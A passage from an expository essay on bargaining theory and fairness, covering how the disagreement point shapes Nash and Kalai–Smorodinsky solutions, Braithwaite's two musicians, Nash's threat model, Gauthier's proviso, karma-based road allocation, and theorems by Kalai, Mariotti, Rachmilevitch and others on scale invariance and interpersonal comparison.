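The formulas give the same answer whether party 2 improved its fallback by saving, by finding another partner or by robbing party 1. The fairness of the original fallbacks doesn't affect the answer either. The Institute for New Economic Thinking essay illustrates this with an example from Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). When there is unemployment, workers may accept very low wages because their only alternative is to starve. The essay points out that the Nash solution measures gains from this status quo whether or not it is fair.

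To put numbers on the example, suppose a worker adds £100 a day to a firm's revenue and both sides value money in proportion to its amount. If he refuses the job, he gets nothing. The firm hires someone else at the same wage and loses only £10 a day in training costs. Both solutions then set the wage at £10. The firm makes £90 with him and would make £80 without him, so each side is £10 better off than its fallback. (A starving worker would probably be risk averse, which would lower the Nash wage further.)

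This division is equal by the solutions' own measure, which equates the worker's starvation with the firm's profit of £80 because each is what would happen without an agreement. If the state paid every unemployed person £40 a day, the same calculation would give a wage of £50, although the worker would be no more productive.

### Two musicians in adjoining flats

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), tried to find a fair arrangement for two neighbours who disturb each other, a classical pianist called Luke and a jazz trumpeter called Matthew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives the utilities:

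| Who plays that evening | Luke | Matthew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luke alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1/9 |

Each likes best to play alone. They differ about the bad evenings, since Luke prefers silence to noise and Matthew prefers noise to silence.

Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, describes the method, which builds on an arbitration scheme by Howard Raiffa. Raiffa's scheme requires utilities to be comparable, and Braithwaite proposed a way to make them so. We can work through the calculation with the numbers above.

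1. Find each man's prudential strategy, the mixture of playing and silence that guarantees him the most whatever his neighbour does. Luke plays on a random quarter of evenings and Matthew on a random fifth.
2. Find each man's counter-prudential strategy, which holds the other to as little as possible. Luke plays on 90% of evenings and Matthew on 62.5%.
3. Assume that each man gains equally by switching from the prudential to the counter-prudential strategy while the other remains prudential. Luke gains 0.368 on his scale and Matthew 0.307 on his, so one of Matthew's units equals 1.2 of Luke's.
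4. Subtract 1.2 times Matthew's utility from Luke's to get Luke's relative advantage. Luke tries to make it as large as possible and Matthew as small as possible. Each does better by playing, whatever the other does, so the fallback is noise every evening.
5. Move to the efficient arrangement that leaves the relative advantage unchanged.

Luke gets 17 evenings out of 43 and Matthew gets 26. In the common unit, they gain equally over the fallback.

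Step 3 uses an explicit exchange rate, yet the result is scale invariant. If we multiplied Matthew's utilities by ten, his gain from switching strategies would also be multiplied by ten, and the new exchange rate would cancel the change. Suppes regretted that the case for the common unit depended almost entirely on geometry, which he doubted would do much to persuade the two men to accept an arbitrator's advice.

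The division also depends heavily on the fallback. The next table gives Luke's share of the evenings when the fallback is noise and when it is silence, keeping the rate of 1.2 for the equal-gains rule.

| Rule | Fallback: both play | Fallback: neither plays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal gains in the common unit | 17/43 (40%) | 26/43 (60%) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4/11 (36%) | 27/62 (44%) |
| Nash | 1/14 (7%) | 13/42 (31%) |

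In the common unit, changing the fallback from noise to silence exactly reverses the division. The Nash solution gives Luke fewer evenings with either fallback, partly because he finds the trumpet fairly tolerable. Luke values an evening of listening to Matthew at half of his own best evening, while Matthew values an evening of listening to Luke at only 2/9 of his own best evening.

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected to the idea that Matthew should get more time because he has a threat advantage, meaning that he has less to fear from a breakdown. The objection is clearest if Matthew doesn't care whether Luke plays. Both of them playing at once is then as good for him as playing alone, so any agreement that leaves him no worse off than his fallback must let him play every evening, and Luke would never have an evening to himself.

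Rawls imagines people choosing principles for judging complaints before they know which cases the principles will apply to. Each chooses as if an enemy were going to assign him his place. Someone who might turn out to be either musician would have little reason to accept a rule that rewards not minding noise. Rawls also assumes that these people are equal enough in power that none can dominate the others, which excludes the largest threat advantages. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later statement of the same view, in which Rawls says that threat advantage "is not the basis of political justice", and neither are political power, wealth or native endowments.

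### Nash's model of threats

So far the fallback has been fixed, but in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the parties choose it. Each party commits to a threat that it will carry out if they don't agree. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the Nash solution then determines the agreement. Each party therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the agreement and normally expects not to carry it out.

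We can work out what a threat is worth in the example with three agreements. On the line from C to B, party 2 gets 10 − u₁/2. If the fallback is (d₁, d₂), maximizing the product along this line gives

u₁ = 10 − d₂ + d₁/2.

With the fallback at (0, 3), party 1's utility in the agreement is 7, as before. Lowering party 2's fallback by one unit raises that utility by one unit, while lowering party 1's own fallback by one unit reduces it by half a unit. Suppose party 1 can threaten a strike that would lower each side's fallback by one unit, to (−1, 2). The agreement then changes from (7, 6.5) to (7.5, 6.25), so party 1 gains from the threat even though no strike takes place.

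Party 1 would accept up to two units of harm to itself for each unit of harm to party 2, the same rate at which the Nash solution trades their gains along this line. The model therefore sets an exchange rate between harm to one party and harm to the other. This rate is scale invariant in the sense that changing the units would change the number but not the parties' threats. Braithwaite's calculation has a similar structure, but its exchange rate is fixed in advance, while Nash's comes from the agreement itself.

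Nash's model also requires Luke to threaten noise, which he hates. If he threatened silence while Matthew threatened to play, a breakdown would give Matthew his best outcome, and Luke would get no evenings. By threatening to play, Luke gets one evening in fourteen. Matthew threatens to play too, because if he threatened silence while Luke threatened to play, Luke would get every evening.

This is a plausible account of hard bargaining when threats are credible. But an arbitrator who followed it would give a party more for being able to harm others at little loss to itself.

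### Prediction and reasons to comply

Some would answer these objections by denying that bargaining theory is about fairness. The Institute for New Economic Thinking essay accepts that the theory can help explain bargaining within households and between employers and workers, where the fallback clearly matters, but doubts that it can offer much guidance on how resources ought to be allocated. On this view, someone who uses the theory to predict a wage of £10 is not endorsing poverty.

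The same distinction applies to explanations of why people care about fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Skyrms modelled a population whose members claim a third, a half or two thirds of a good, and two members get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. From most starting points, people who claim half eventually take over. This might explain why an equal split seems natural, but similar models explain why honour killings persist, and nobody thinks those explanations justify the killings.

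The predictive view is consistent, but if the Nash solution is only a forecast, an arbitrator can't justify imposing it by saying that it avoids comparing people's utilities.

Someone who wants to justify an outcome by its fallback can argue that people need a reason to keep their agreements. If an award made Matthew worse off than noise would, he would go back to playing every night. But this argument supports using the fallback only to set a minimum for each man, and every possible division of the evenings is better for both men than noise. Matthew would get 2/9 instead of 1/9 even if Luke played every night, and Luke would get 1/2 instead of 0 even if Matthew did. The minimum therefore rules out no division, yet changing the fallback from silence to noise cuts Luke's share under the Nash solution from 31% to 7%.

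Matthew might still refuse arbitration if he expected to get more by bargaining. That gives an arbitrator a practical reason to stay fairly close to what bargaining would produce, but it doesn't make the result fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* (2004) uses Brian Barry's phrase "justice as mutual advantage" for theories that start from the parties' relative strength. It finds that they leave little room for redistribution and fail even a minimal standard of impartiality.

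### Removing coercion from the fallback

Gauthier agreed that the fallback can't just be whatever people could get by force. *Morals by Agreement* therefore adds a condition, adapted from John Locke, that applies before minimax relative concession. Nobody may improve their own position through interaction that worsens someone else's, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Someone's position is worsened if they end up worse off than they would have been in the other person's absence. The parties then bargain from what they would have without gains that violate this condition.

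His reason appeals to the parties' interests as well as to fairness. Suppose a gang offers to stop robbing a farmer in return for a yearly payment. If the farmer agrees and the gang disbands, he no longer has a reason to pay, because the danger that made the agreement worthwhile is gone. Rational people will willingly keep an agreement only if it doesn't depend on coercion that the agreement ends.

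To apply the proviso, we ask whether the farmer is worse off than he would have been without the gang. This compares two situations of the same person, so we don't need to compare the farmer's welfare with the gang's. Gauthier can therefore correct this kind of unfairness using only the information that scale-invariant solutions allow, plus some history and a rule about what counts as worsening someone's position.

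But the proviso doesn't help Sen's workers unless the firm caused their poverty. If the firm had never existed, a worker with no other job would still have nothing, so his fallback is still starvation. We might object that the firm's owners or their ancestors took land that the worker could otherwise have farmed. Then the correction depends on how far back we look, and the arbitrator needs a theory of property before the bargain can begin.

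For the musicians, setting each man's fallback at what he would have in the other's absence creates a different difficulty, because no arrangement can provide both fallbacks. Matthew and Luke could each play undisturbed every evening if the other lived elsewhere. If that is worth 1 to each, the fallbacks are (1, 1). But on any evening, a man who plays leaves the other worse off than he would be without a neighbour, and a man who stays silent is worse off himself. The arbitrator has to decide who has the right to play or to have quiet, and that decision largely settles how to divide the evenings.

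### A benchmark for sharing road space

In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) defend the fallback as a way to avoid comparing people's utilities. They study the repeated allocation of public resources, such as places in a motorway's priority lanes. Drivers bid each day with tokens that they can't buy or sell. The highest bidders use the lanes and give up tokens, and the system redistributes these tokens to all users. Someone who gives way today therefore has more tokens for a day when they are in a hurry.

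The scheme aims to maximize a Nash product, the product of the drivers' gains. A driver's gain is their long-run average benefit minus their benefit under a benchmark, here a motorway without priority lanes. Elokda and colleagues claim that the benchmark permits "meaningful interpersonal trade-offs without making interpersonal comparisons", because the scheme measures each person's improvement only against that person's own benchmark. They also want scale invariance for a practical reason, since drivers would exaggerate their urgency if the system gave priority to whoever reported the most.

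Repetition makes the claim more plausible than it was for a single dose of antivenom. Elokda and colleagues acknowledge that in many one-off problems, using the Nash product means allocating at random, regardless of differences between people. But over many days, we can learn how urgent a driver's trip today is compared with their other trips. Someone who is rarely in a hurry can then get priority when it matters, without anyone claiming that their urgency is greater than another driver's on an absolute scale.

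Even so, the trade-off requires more than measuring each driver's percentage improvement over the benchmark separately. It also requires a rule that relates the two drivers, and under the Nash product, equal percentage gains and losses cancel out. The formula allows other rules through its weights, which the benchmark doesn't determine. Elokda and colleagues suggest, for example, that emergency caregivers might have more weight in access to fast lanes.

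The choice of benchmark also affects the outcome. Suppose two drivers compete for one place each day and value every day equally. If neither has access under the benchmark, each gets the place on half the days. If the benchmark is instead an existing toll that one driver can afford on 30% of days and the other can never afford, maximizing the product gives the first driver 65% of the days and the second 35%. Elokda and colleagues avoid this result by choosing a benchmark without priority lanes, where everyone is worst off. They criticize tolls for turning inequalities of wealth into unequal access to the road, and a benchmark that included the toll would do the same.

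Their benchmark still assigns the same zero to a cleaner who would lose her job for being late and a retired man who would only be bored in traffic. That may be the right policy for a road authority, which can't investigate every driver's life. But it is a decision to disregard how bad the benchmark is for each of them, and the formula would be the same even if the authority knew how bad it was.

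### What it takes to correct a fallback

An arbitrator can correct some unfair fallbacks without comparing people, depending on what makes them unfair. If party 2 raised its fallback from 0 to 3 by stealing something from party 1, the arbitrator can reset both fallbacks to what they would have been without the theft. If the stolen thing no longer exists, party 2 can pay enough to make party 1 as well off, by party 1's own preferences, as before the theft. The arbitrator needs to know what happened and who owned what, but not how the two parties' welfare compares.

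A starving worker may have suffered no theft that we could undo. The arbitrator might still replace his fallback of £0 with the £40 he needs to live on, on the grounds that nobody should have to bargain from less than they need to live on. This comparison uses a shared zero that, unlike the original fallback, has the same significance in everyone's life. People can need different amounts to reach it, so the arbitrator has to judge each person's needs, but not how much more a pound does for the worker than for the firm's owner.

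But changing the number in the formula works only if the award is binding or if all workers really have the £40, as they would with an unemployment benefit. Otherwise, if the arbitrator pretends that this worker has £40 and proposes a wage of £50, the firm can hire someone else for £10 and keep £80 after training costs.

An arbitrator who wants the parties to start out equally well off needs more than a common zero. To find a disagreement point where they are equally well off, the arbitrator must compare their utility levels, which scale-invariant solutions were supposed to make unnecessary. We could try to avoid these comparisons by equalizing something we can count, such as income. List notes that comparing people's incomes raises no problem of principle, but that incomes may not be what matters morally.

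Counting evenings is the obvious way to choose a fallback for the musicians, and it suggests that they play on alternate nights if they can't agree. This arrangement is already efficient, so every solution that leaves nobody worse off than the fallback must return the same arrangement. The arbitrator has then settled the dispute by counting evenings, before using any bargaining formula.

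## Theorems on scale invariance and comparisons between people

Most bargains have no unit, such as an evening, that both parties can count. Several theorems show what an arbitrator can promise the parties in such cases and which promises require their utilities to be comparable.

### Nobody loses when the options improve

In his 1977 paper, Kalai asked what follows from requiring that no party end up worse off when new agreements become possible and the fallback stays the same. Both scale-invariant solutions violate this condition. In the earlier example, party 1 ended up worse off under both when B improved from (0, 10) to (0, 16), although every old agreement was still available.

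Kalai combined the condition with three others:

- No feasible agreement is better for every party than the selected one.
- Every party gets more than its fallback.
- Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number multiplies the selected utilities by that number.

He proved that only the proportional solutions satisfy all four. A proportional solution fixes a ratio between the parties' gains, such as 1:1 or 2:1, and selects the best feasible point with that ratio. The egalitarian solution uses the ratio 1:1.

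We can follow the idea of the proof in the example with three agreements, whose feasible set has corners (0, 0), A = (10, 0), C = (8, 6) and B = (0, 10).

1. Start with a simpler problem, a triangle in which the parties' utilities can add up to at most 1. The rule has to select some point on its sloping side. Suppose it selects (1/2, 1/2).
2. Enlarge the triangle until its corners are at (13.33, 0) and (0, 13.33). The selected point becomes (6.67, 6.67), which lies on the edge of the feasible set in the example.
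3. Shrink the triangle to the region with corners (0, 0), (10, 0), (6.67, 6.67) and (0, 10). Neither party can gain from this, because it would then lose when we put the removed options back. So neither gets more than 6.67. At every other point within that limit, both parties could still do better, so the rule must select (6.67, 6.67) again.
4. Enlarge this region to the whole feasible set. Neither party may lose, so each gets at least 6.67, and (6.67, 6.67) is the only feasible point that achieves this.

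If the rule had selected (2/3, 1/3) in the first step, the same argument would have led to (8.57, 4.29). The ratio chosen for one triangle therefore determines the outcome of every other problem, whatever the parties are bargaining about.

A fixed ratio of gains conflicts with scale invariance. Multiplying party 2's utilities by 10 turns equal gains into a ratio of 1:10, so a rule that requires 1:1 must select a different agreement. The only ratios that stay the same under every change of units are 1:0 and 0:1, which give one party nothing beyond its fallback, and Kalai's second condition excludes them. An arbitrator who wants to guarantee that new options never hurt anyone must therefore decide how the parties' units compare before seeing what they can agree on.

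The arbitrator could still make this decision by a convention like List's, which uses two states outside the bargain to set each party's unit of utility. How a party writes down its utilities would then make no difference, and the ratio would mean the same in every problem. But the arbitrator would be making an interpersonal comparison, openly and in advance.

Kalai also derived the proportional solutions from a condition he called "step-by-step negotiations" (Thomson, 2022, *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*). It requires the outcome to be the same whether the parties settle everything at once or first agree on part of the options and then use that agreement as the fallback for the rest. Suppose the parties first bargain without C. All three solutions in the table then give them 5 each, and (5, 5) is their fallback once C is available.

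| Solution | One round | Two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egalitarian | (6.67, 6.67) | (6.67, 6.67) |
| Nash | (8, 6) | (7.5, 6.25) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.67, 6.67) | (7, 6.5) |

Party 1 does better with one round under the Nash solution and with two rounds under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. An arbitrator who uses either rule therefore also has to justify the choice of agenda.

### A test that swaps the parties' gains

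Mariotti's theorem is more favourable to the Nash solution. It replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition about removing options that Nash used in his proof, with a test named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. Thomson reports that Nash later had misgivings about the independence condition. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti accepts it as a principle for one person's choices but finds it hard to see why a fair arbitrator should have to satisfy it.

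An agreement fails the Suppes–Sen test if another feasible agreement is better for both parties, either as it stands or after we swap the parties' gains. Suppose one unit for party 2 is worth 7/6 of a unit for party 1. In party 1's units, C then gives the parties gains of 8 and 7, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery gives them 6.67 and 7.78. The lottery fails the test because swapping the gains at C gives 7 and 8, which is better for both parties. Someone could therefore prefer the lottery to C only if they cared which party got which gain.

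Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant solution that passes this test in every problem. The proof that it passes is short. The Nash solution maximizes the product of gains, and swapping two gains doesn't change their product, so no agreement can beat the Nash solution after a swap. Because the Nash solution is scale invariant, it passes in all units.

For the other half, suppose a scale-invariant rule selects gains s₁ and s₂ instead of the Nash gains g₁* and g₂*, and let one unit for party 2 be worth λ units for party 1. The swapped Nash gains are better for both parties if

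λg₂* > s₁ and g₁* > λs₂,

which means that λ lies between s₁/g₂* and g₁*/s₂. There is always such a λ, because s₁s₂ is less than g₁*g₂*. (If s₂ is 0, any large enough λ will do.) For the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery the range runs from 6.67/6, or 1.11, to 8/6.67, or 1.2, and 7/6 falls inside it. Since the rule is scale invariant, it selects the same agreement at that exchange rate as at any other, and so fails the test there.

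Mariotti finds it surprising that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails the Suppes–Sen test, since the solution is efficient and symmetric. But symmetry restricts a rule only when the parties' positions are interchangeable, while the test also applies when they are not. Mariotti adds that Gauthier, who had based his theory of morality on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, seems to have come to prefer Nash's by 1993.

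Mariotti says the theorem still holds if we apply the swap only when the swapped version of the selected agreement is feasible. This is Mariotti's reply to the objection that the swapped version is often not feasible, so it shouldn't matter whether something beats it. In the example, the swapped lottery is feasible and would give the parties 7.78 and 6.67. C gives both of them more.

The test relies on comparisons that the Nash solution never uses. Mariotti reconciles the two by distinguishing whether a comparison has a true answer from whether anyone can find it. He quotes Jon Elster and John Roemer, who point out that it either was or wasn't raining when Caesar crossed the Rubicon, even if we can never find out which. Similarly, an arbitrator may believe that a true exchange rate between two people's gains exists without knowing what it is. If the arbitrator also accepts the Suppes–Sen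 test, it is safest to use a rule that passes at every possible rate, and the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that does. Mariotti thinks that if the arbitrator did learn that playing the trumpet is worth twice as much to one man as playing the drums is to another, this should affect how much each may play.

This justification of the Nash solution is fairly narrow. The antivenom coin toss passes the test even when it gives the hiker an expected gain of 500 and the collector 0.5, because no other lottery can give one of them more than 500 and the other more than 0.5. In comparable units, the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions also pass, although only the utilitarian one is likely to save the hiker. Mariotti describes the test as a common denominator that hardly discriminates between theories of justice. He also proves that the Nash solution, and therefore the coin toss, passes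 a stricter test, which requires that no feasible agreement be better for both parties than an average of the selected gains and their swapped version. The same argument applies because averaging makes the gains more equal and raises their product.

Mariotti also reports a result by Joseph Greenberg that shows how much comparison of people's utilities the other conditions can involve. The result drops scale invariance but keeps efficiency, symmetry and independence. It assumes that the parties can always accept less but can't use lotteries, so the feasible set needn't be convex. Under these assumptions, the egalitarian solution is the only one that satisfies the other three conditions.

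To see why, suppose we add the swapped version of every feasible agreement to the feasible set. The enlarged set is symmetric, so the solution must give the parties equal utilities, and efficiency requires it to be the best such point. Swapping doesn't change that point, so it was feasible before the additions. By independence, it is still the solution when we remove them. (This argument fails if lotteries are allowed. In the example's original units, a coin toss between C and its swapped version gives the parties 7 each, which they couldn't reach before.) An arbitrator who applies symmetry in whatever units the parties supply has therefore equated one party's unit with the other's.

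### Bounds set by rules that do compare

Mariotti assumes that the exchange rate between people's utilities is unknown. Rachmilevitch instead assumes that utilities are comparable within each problem, so that we can add or equate gains there, and he reads scale invariance as a principle that relates different groups of people. This lets him ask whether a scale-invariant rule can be a compromise between rules that compare utilities.

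One of these rules is the equal-loss solution, the best feasible point at which every party falls short of its ideal by the same amount. It reflects the idea that if I sacrifice this much, you should too. The egalitarian solution applies the same idea to gains. An arbitrator who finds both ideas reasonable might guarantee each party at least the smaller of the two amounts it would get under these solutions. Rachmilevitch (2011) proves in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* that, for two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-invariant rule that always meets this guarantee.

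In most units the guarantee is weak. When we multiply party 2's utilities by 10, equal gains give (9.68, 9.68) and equal losses give (1.67, 91.7), so party 1 is guaranteed only 1.67 and party 2 only 9.68. But in the original units both parties' best outcomes are 10, so equal gains and equal losses coincide at (6.67, 6.67), which is the only outcome that satisfies the guarantee. A scale-invariant rule must then select the same lottery in all other units. The general proof works the same way, by rescaling one party's utilities until both parties' best outcomes are equal.

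The antivenom case shows how much of this result comes from scale invariance. If the dose is worth 1,000 to the hiker and 1 to the collector, equalizing gains gives the hiker a 1 in 1,001 chance of getting it, and equalizing losses gives him a 1,000 in 1,001 chance. The guarantee permits any probability between these two. If the dose is worth the same to both claimants, equal gains and equal losses both require a fair coin toss. Scale invariance then requires the same coin toss for the hiker and the collector, even though they have very different amounts at stake. Rachmilevitch's two fairness principles don't imply that such people should be treated like claimants with equal stakes, so anyone who rejects the coin toss can accept both principles and reject scale invariance.

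He obtains the Nash solution by replacing the equal-loss solution with the utilitarian one. *Fairness, Efficiency, and the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2011) defines a rule as balancing fairness and efficiency if each party's utility lies between what the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions would give it. For two parties, the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that does this. A later statement of the result also requires that small changes in the problem not cause jumps in the outcome. The proof rescales utilities by the Harsanyi–Shapley weights. In the example, this makes C both the egalitarian and the utilitarian solution, so the rule must select C.

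If an arbitrator accepts all three comparing rules as legitimate and guarantees each party at least the smallest of the three amounts, the range is wider. Rachmilevitch shows that a continuous, scale-invariant rule for two parties meets this guarantee exactly when it gives each party at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky utilities. In the example, that means between 6.67 and 8 for party 1 and between 6 and 6.67 for party 2. He singles out the Nash solution by adding the condition that the selected agreement shouldn't change if the fallback moves part of the way towards it. Such a move could represent a chance that the agreement goes ahead even if the talks fail. Moving the fallback halfway to C leaves the Nash solution at C, but moving it halfway to the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery changes that solution from (6.67, 6.67) to about (6.90, 6.55).

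Theorists disagree about whether the Nash solution's compromise favors total utility or equality. In *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* (2015), Rachmilevitch argues that it gives more weight to the total. Rachmilevitch later cites Brock, who in 1979 called the solution egalitarian because it equates the ratio of the parties' utilities with the ratio of their marginal utilities.

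### Why the compromise fails with three parties

These reconciliations work only for two parties. For three or more, Rachmilevitch proves that no scale-invariant rule can stay within the egalitarian and utilitarian bounds. We can show why with an example. Suppose three parties each get zero utility if they don't agree, and can agree on X, Y, Z, a lottery among them, or anything that gives them less. The last column multiplies their utilities by 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12 before adding them.

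| Agreement | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Sum | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 3 | 4 | 12 | 19 | 3 |
| Y | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 13.2 | 2.93 |
| Z | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 2.92 |

In the weighted units, X gives each party 1 and has the largest sum, so it is both the egalitarian and the utilitarian solution. A rule that stays within the bounds must select X. If the rule is scale invariant, it must also select X in the original units. But in those units the egalitarian solution is Y and the utilitarian solution is Z. Party 2 would get 4.4 from one and 5 from the other, but it gets only 4 from X. It can fairly complain that it does worse under the compromise than under either principle the compromise was meant to combine.

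This can't happen with two parties, because their efficient outcomes form a curve. The Nash solution lies between the other two solutions on that curve, so each party gets at least the smaller of the amounts those two solutions would give it. With three parties, the efficient outcomes form a surface, and no such ordering exists.

The guarantee based on equal losses can fail even earlier because, as Rachmilevitch notes, an equal-loss solution may not exist with three or more parties. Suppose three people can share £10, but the third can use at most £1. Their best outcomes are £10, £10 and £1. To lose equal amounts, each would have to give up about £3.67, which would leave the third person below the fallback.

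### Arrow's theorem and a fixed zero

Social choice theory asks for more than bargaining theory does. It looks for a ranking of all the options, whatever people's preferences are, instead of a single agreement. List states the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem in terms of utilities:

- The method produces a ranking for every possible combination of utility functions.
- If everyone has a higher utility in x than in y, x ranks above y.
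- The ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities in x and y. Arrow called this independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always decide the ranking.

Arrow proved that no method satisfies all four conditions if utilities show only how each person ranks the options. Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* that this remains true for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which also reflect preferences over lotteries, as long as each person's scale has its own zero and unit.

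The reason is that the third condition lets us look at only two options at a time. Mr. Smith's 0.7 for the Buick described its place between two other outcomes, so defining it took three options. With only two options and a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, we can learn only which option he prefers, since we can turn utilities of 3 and 5 into 0 and 1, or into 10 and 1,000. Every pairwise comparison therefore loses its cardinal information, and Arrow's original problem returns.

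If we measure everyone's utility from the same reference outcome, we can compare the ratios of a person's gains without choosing a unit. If x gives someone 6 and y gives them 3, then x is twice as far above the reference as y for that person, whatever unit we use. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Kaneko and Nakamura (1979) assume there is an outcome, called the origin, that is one of the worst for everybody. They prove that only one ranking then satisfies a small set of rationality conditions. It places x above y if the product of people's gains over the origin is larger in x. This ranking extends the Nash solution from selecting an agreement to ranking every option.

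Of Arrow's conditions, the Nash product gives up independence. For example, C gives the parties utilities of (8, 6), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery gives each of them 6.67. If the reference outcome is (0, 0), the products of their gains are 48 and 44.4, so C ranks higher. If party 2 comes to value the reference outcome at 3, the products become 24 and 24.4, and the lottery ranks higher, although neither party's utilities for C or the lottery have changed. Arrow's condition rules out this reversal because the reference outcome is a third option. Mariotti says that the disagreement point matters to his theorem only as a point "for which Arrow's Independence can be violated".

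Nash's solution satisfies a condition with the same name as Arrow's, but Nash's condition applies when options are removed, while Arrow's applies when people's views of two options stay the same and their views of the others change.

If we measure utilities from the origin, the product formally satisfies Arrow's third condition, because we then need only the utilities of x and y to compare them. But this treats the origin as a shared zero, just as bargaining solutions treat the fallback.

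Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, study rankings based on utilities with a fixed zero and a separate unit for each person. They show that when no utility can be negative, every continuous ranking of this kind that respects unanimous improvements is based on a product in which each person's utility may have its own exponent. Those exponents are the weights of the weighted Nash solutions, so equal weights again require a separate assumption. If one person's utility is 0, the product is 0 however well everyone else is doing. They also find that no continuous ranking of this kind can treat every change that helps one person and harms nobody as an improvement.

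If people's utilities can fall below zero, however, every continuous ranking that respects unanimous improvements is a dictatorship. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, gives a simpler proof. Suppose a change from the zero point makes person 1 better off and person 2 worse off. Changing each person's units separately can turn a tiny gain and a huge loss into a huge gain and a tiny loss. The ranking must therefore treat all such changes as improvements or all of them as worsenings.

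Now suppose the ranking treats every change in which one person gains and the other loses as a worsening, whichever person gains. By continuity, some large loss to person 2 alone is worse than some small loss to person 1 alone, which is worse than some even smaller loss to person 2 alone. But changing person 2's unit turns the large loss into the smallest one and leaves person 1's loss unchanged. The ranking would then have to place person 2's smallest loss both above and below person 1's loss. A similar argument rules out treating both kinds of change as improvements. The ranking must therefore favour the same person in every such conflict, however little that person gains and however much the other loses. Nebel extends this result to all other comparisons.

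This qualifies List's finding that a shared zero is enough to escape Arrow's theorem. If utilities can be negative, only a discontinuous ranking escapes it. For example, one such rule ranks options by how many people are above zero and uses person 1's utility only to break ties. No one is a dictator under this rule, but moving one person just above zero can outweigh enormous losses to people who stay above it. The Nash social welfare function avoids the problem because its zero is an outcome so bad that nobody can be below it, such as everyone dying.

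Another objection remains even with such a low origin. Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, points out that a barely noticeable change for someone whose welfare is very low could outweigh enormous changes for others. Suppose, in comparable units, that a policy raises one person from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers another from 1,000 to 400. The product rises from 10 to 12, so the policy counts as an improvement. A defender can reply that we have no comparable units for stating the example. But then the defender can't call the function fair on the grounds that it gives priority to the worse off, because saying who is worse off requires the same comparison.

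## Whether utility numbers are enough for a fair division

Most of the rules in these theorems take utilities as their only input. This involves assuming that the units of utility carry no information (scale invariance) and that nothing except utility is relevant, not even what the parties are dividing (welfarism). An arbitrator can accept either assumption without the other.

Suppose two patients share twelve painkillers. Each tablet gives patient 1 one hour of relief and patient 2 three hours, and both value relief in proportion to how long it lasts. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give them six tablets each, so patient 1 gets 6 hours of relief and patient 2 gets 18. An arbitrator who wants equal relief can drop scale invariance, treat an hour of relief as equally valuable to both, and use the egalitarian solution. Patient 1 then gets nine tablets and patient 2 gets three, so each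 gets 9 hours of relief.

Now suppose two people share twelve bottles of wine, and each bottle gives the second person three times as much pleasure as it gives the first. If the units of pleasure are comparable, these are the same utilities as before, so the egalitarian solution gives nine bottles to the person who enjoys wine less. An arbitrator might well think that a nine-three split is fair for painkillers but an even split is fair for wine. No welfarist rule can give both answers, even if it compares utilities.

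| | Only utilities count | What is divided also counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each party has its own unit | Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky: six each in both cases | Equal division of the goods: six each in both cases |
| The parties share a common unit | Egalitarian: nine and three in both cases | Equal relief for painkillers, equal bottles for wine |

### Different goods with the same utilities

De Clippel gives five problems that look identical when described in utilities. In each, the feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), so the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give each party a utility of 2. The last column of the table shows one way to give both parties that utility.

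| What the parties can agree on | How they value it | An agreement worth 2 to each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any split of $4 in whole dollars | Both in proportion to the amount | $2 each |
| The same splits | Party 1 likes risk, party 2 dislikes it | An 80% chance of $3 for party 1 and $1 for party 2, otherwise $2 each |
| Pairs of sums, up to $16 for party 1 or $4 for party 2 | Both in proportion to the amount | A coin toss between $16 for party 1 and $4 for party 2 |
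| The same pairs | Party 1 dislikes risk, party 2 is neutral | $4 for party 1 and $2 for party 2 |
| Any division of four apples and four bananas | Party 1 counts pieces of fruit, party 2 wants a balance of both kinds | Two apples and two bananas each |

Only the first problem puts the parties in clearly equal positions. De Clippel objects that nobody has given a straightforward argument for a rule that treats all five problems alike, and that it is hard to tell what one accepts by adopting such a rule. He doesn't claim that the rule must be wrong.

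Welfarism also rules out the most familiar way of sharing something, which is to split it equally. Chen and Maskin (1999) show this in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments* with an example that we can adapt to two farmers dividing a supply of water. Farmer 1 gets half of his largest possible crop from the first quarter of the water, while farmer 2 needs three quarters of it to reach half of hers. In this example, if we set each farmer's largest crop to 1, the utilities from any efficient division add up to 1. The feasible set is then a symmetric triangle, so symmetry and efficiency require a utility of 1/2 each. Farmer 1 must therefore get one quarter of the water and farmer 2 three quarters.

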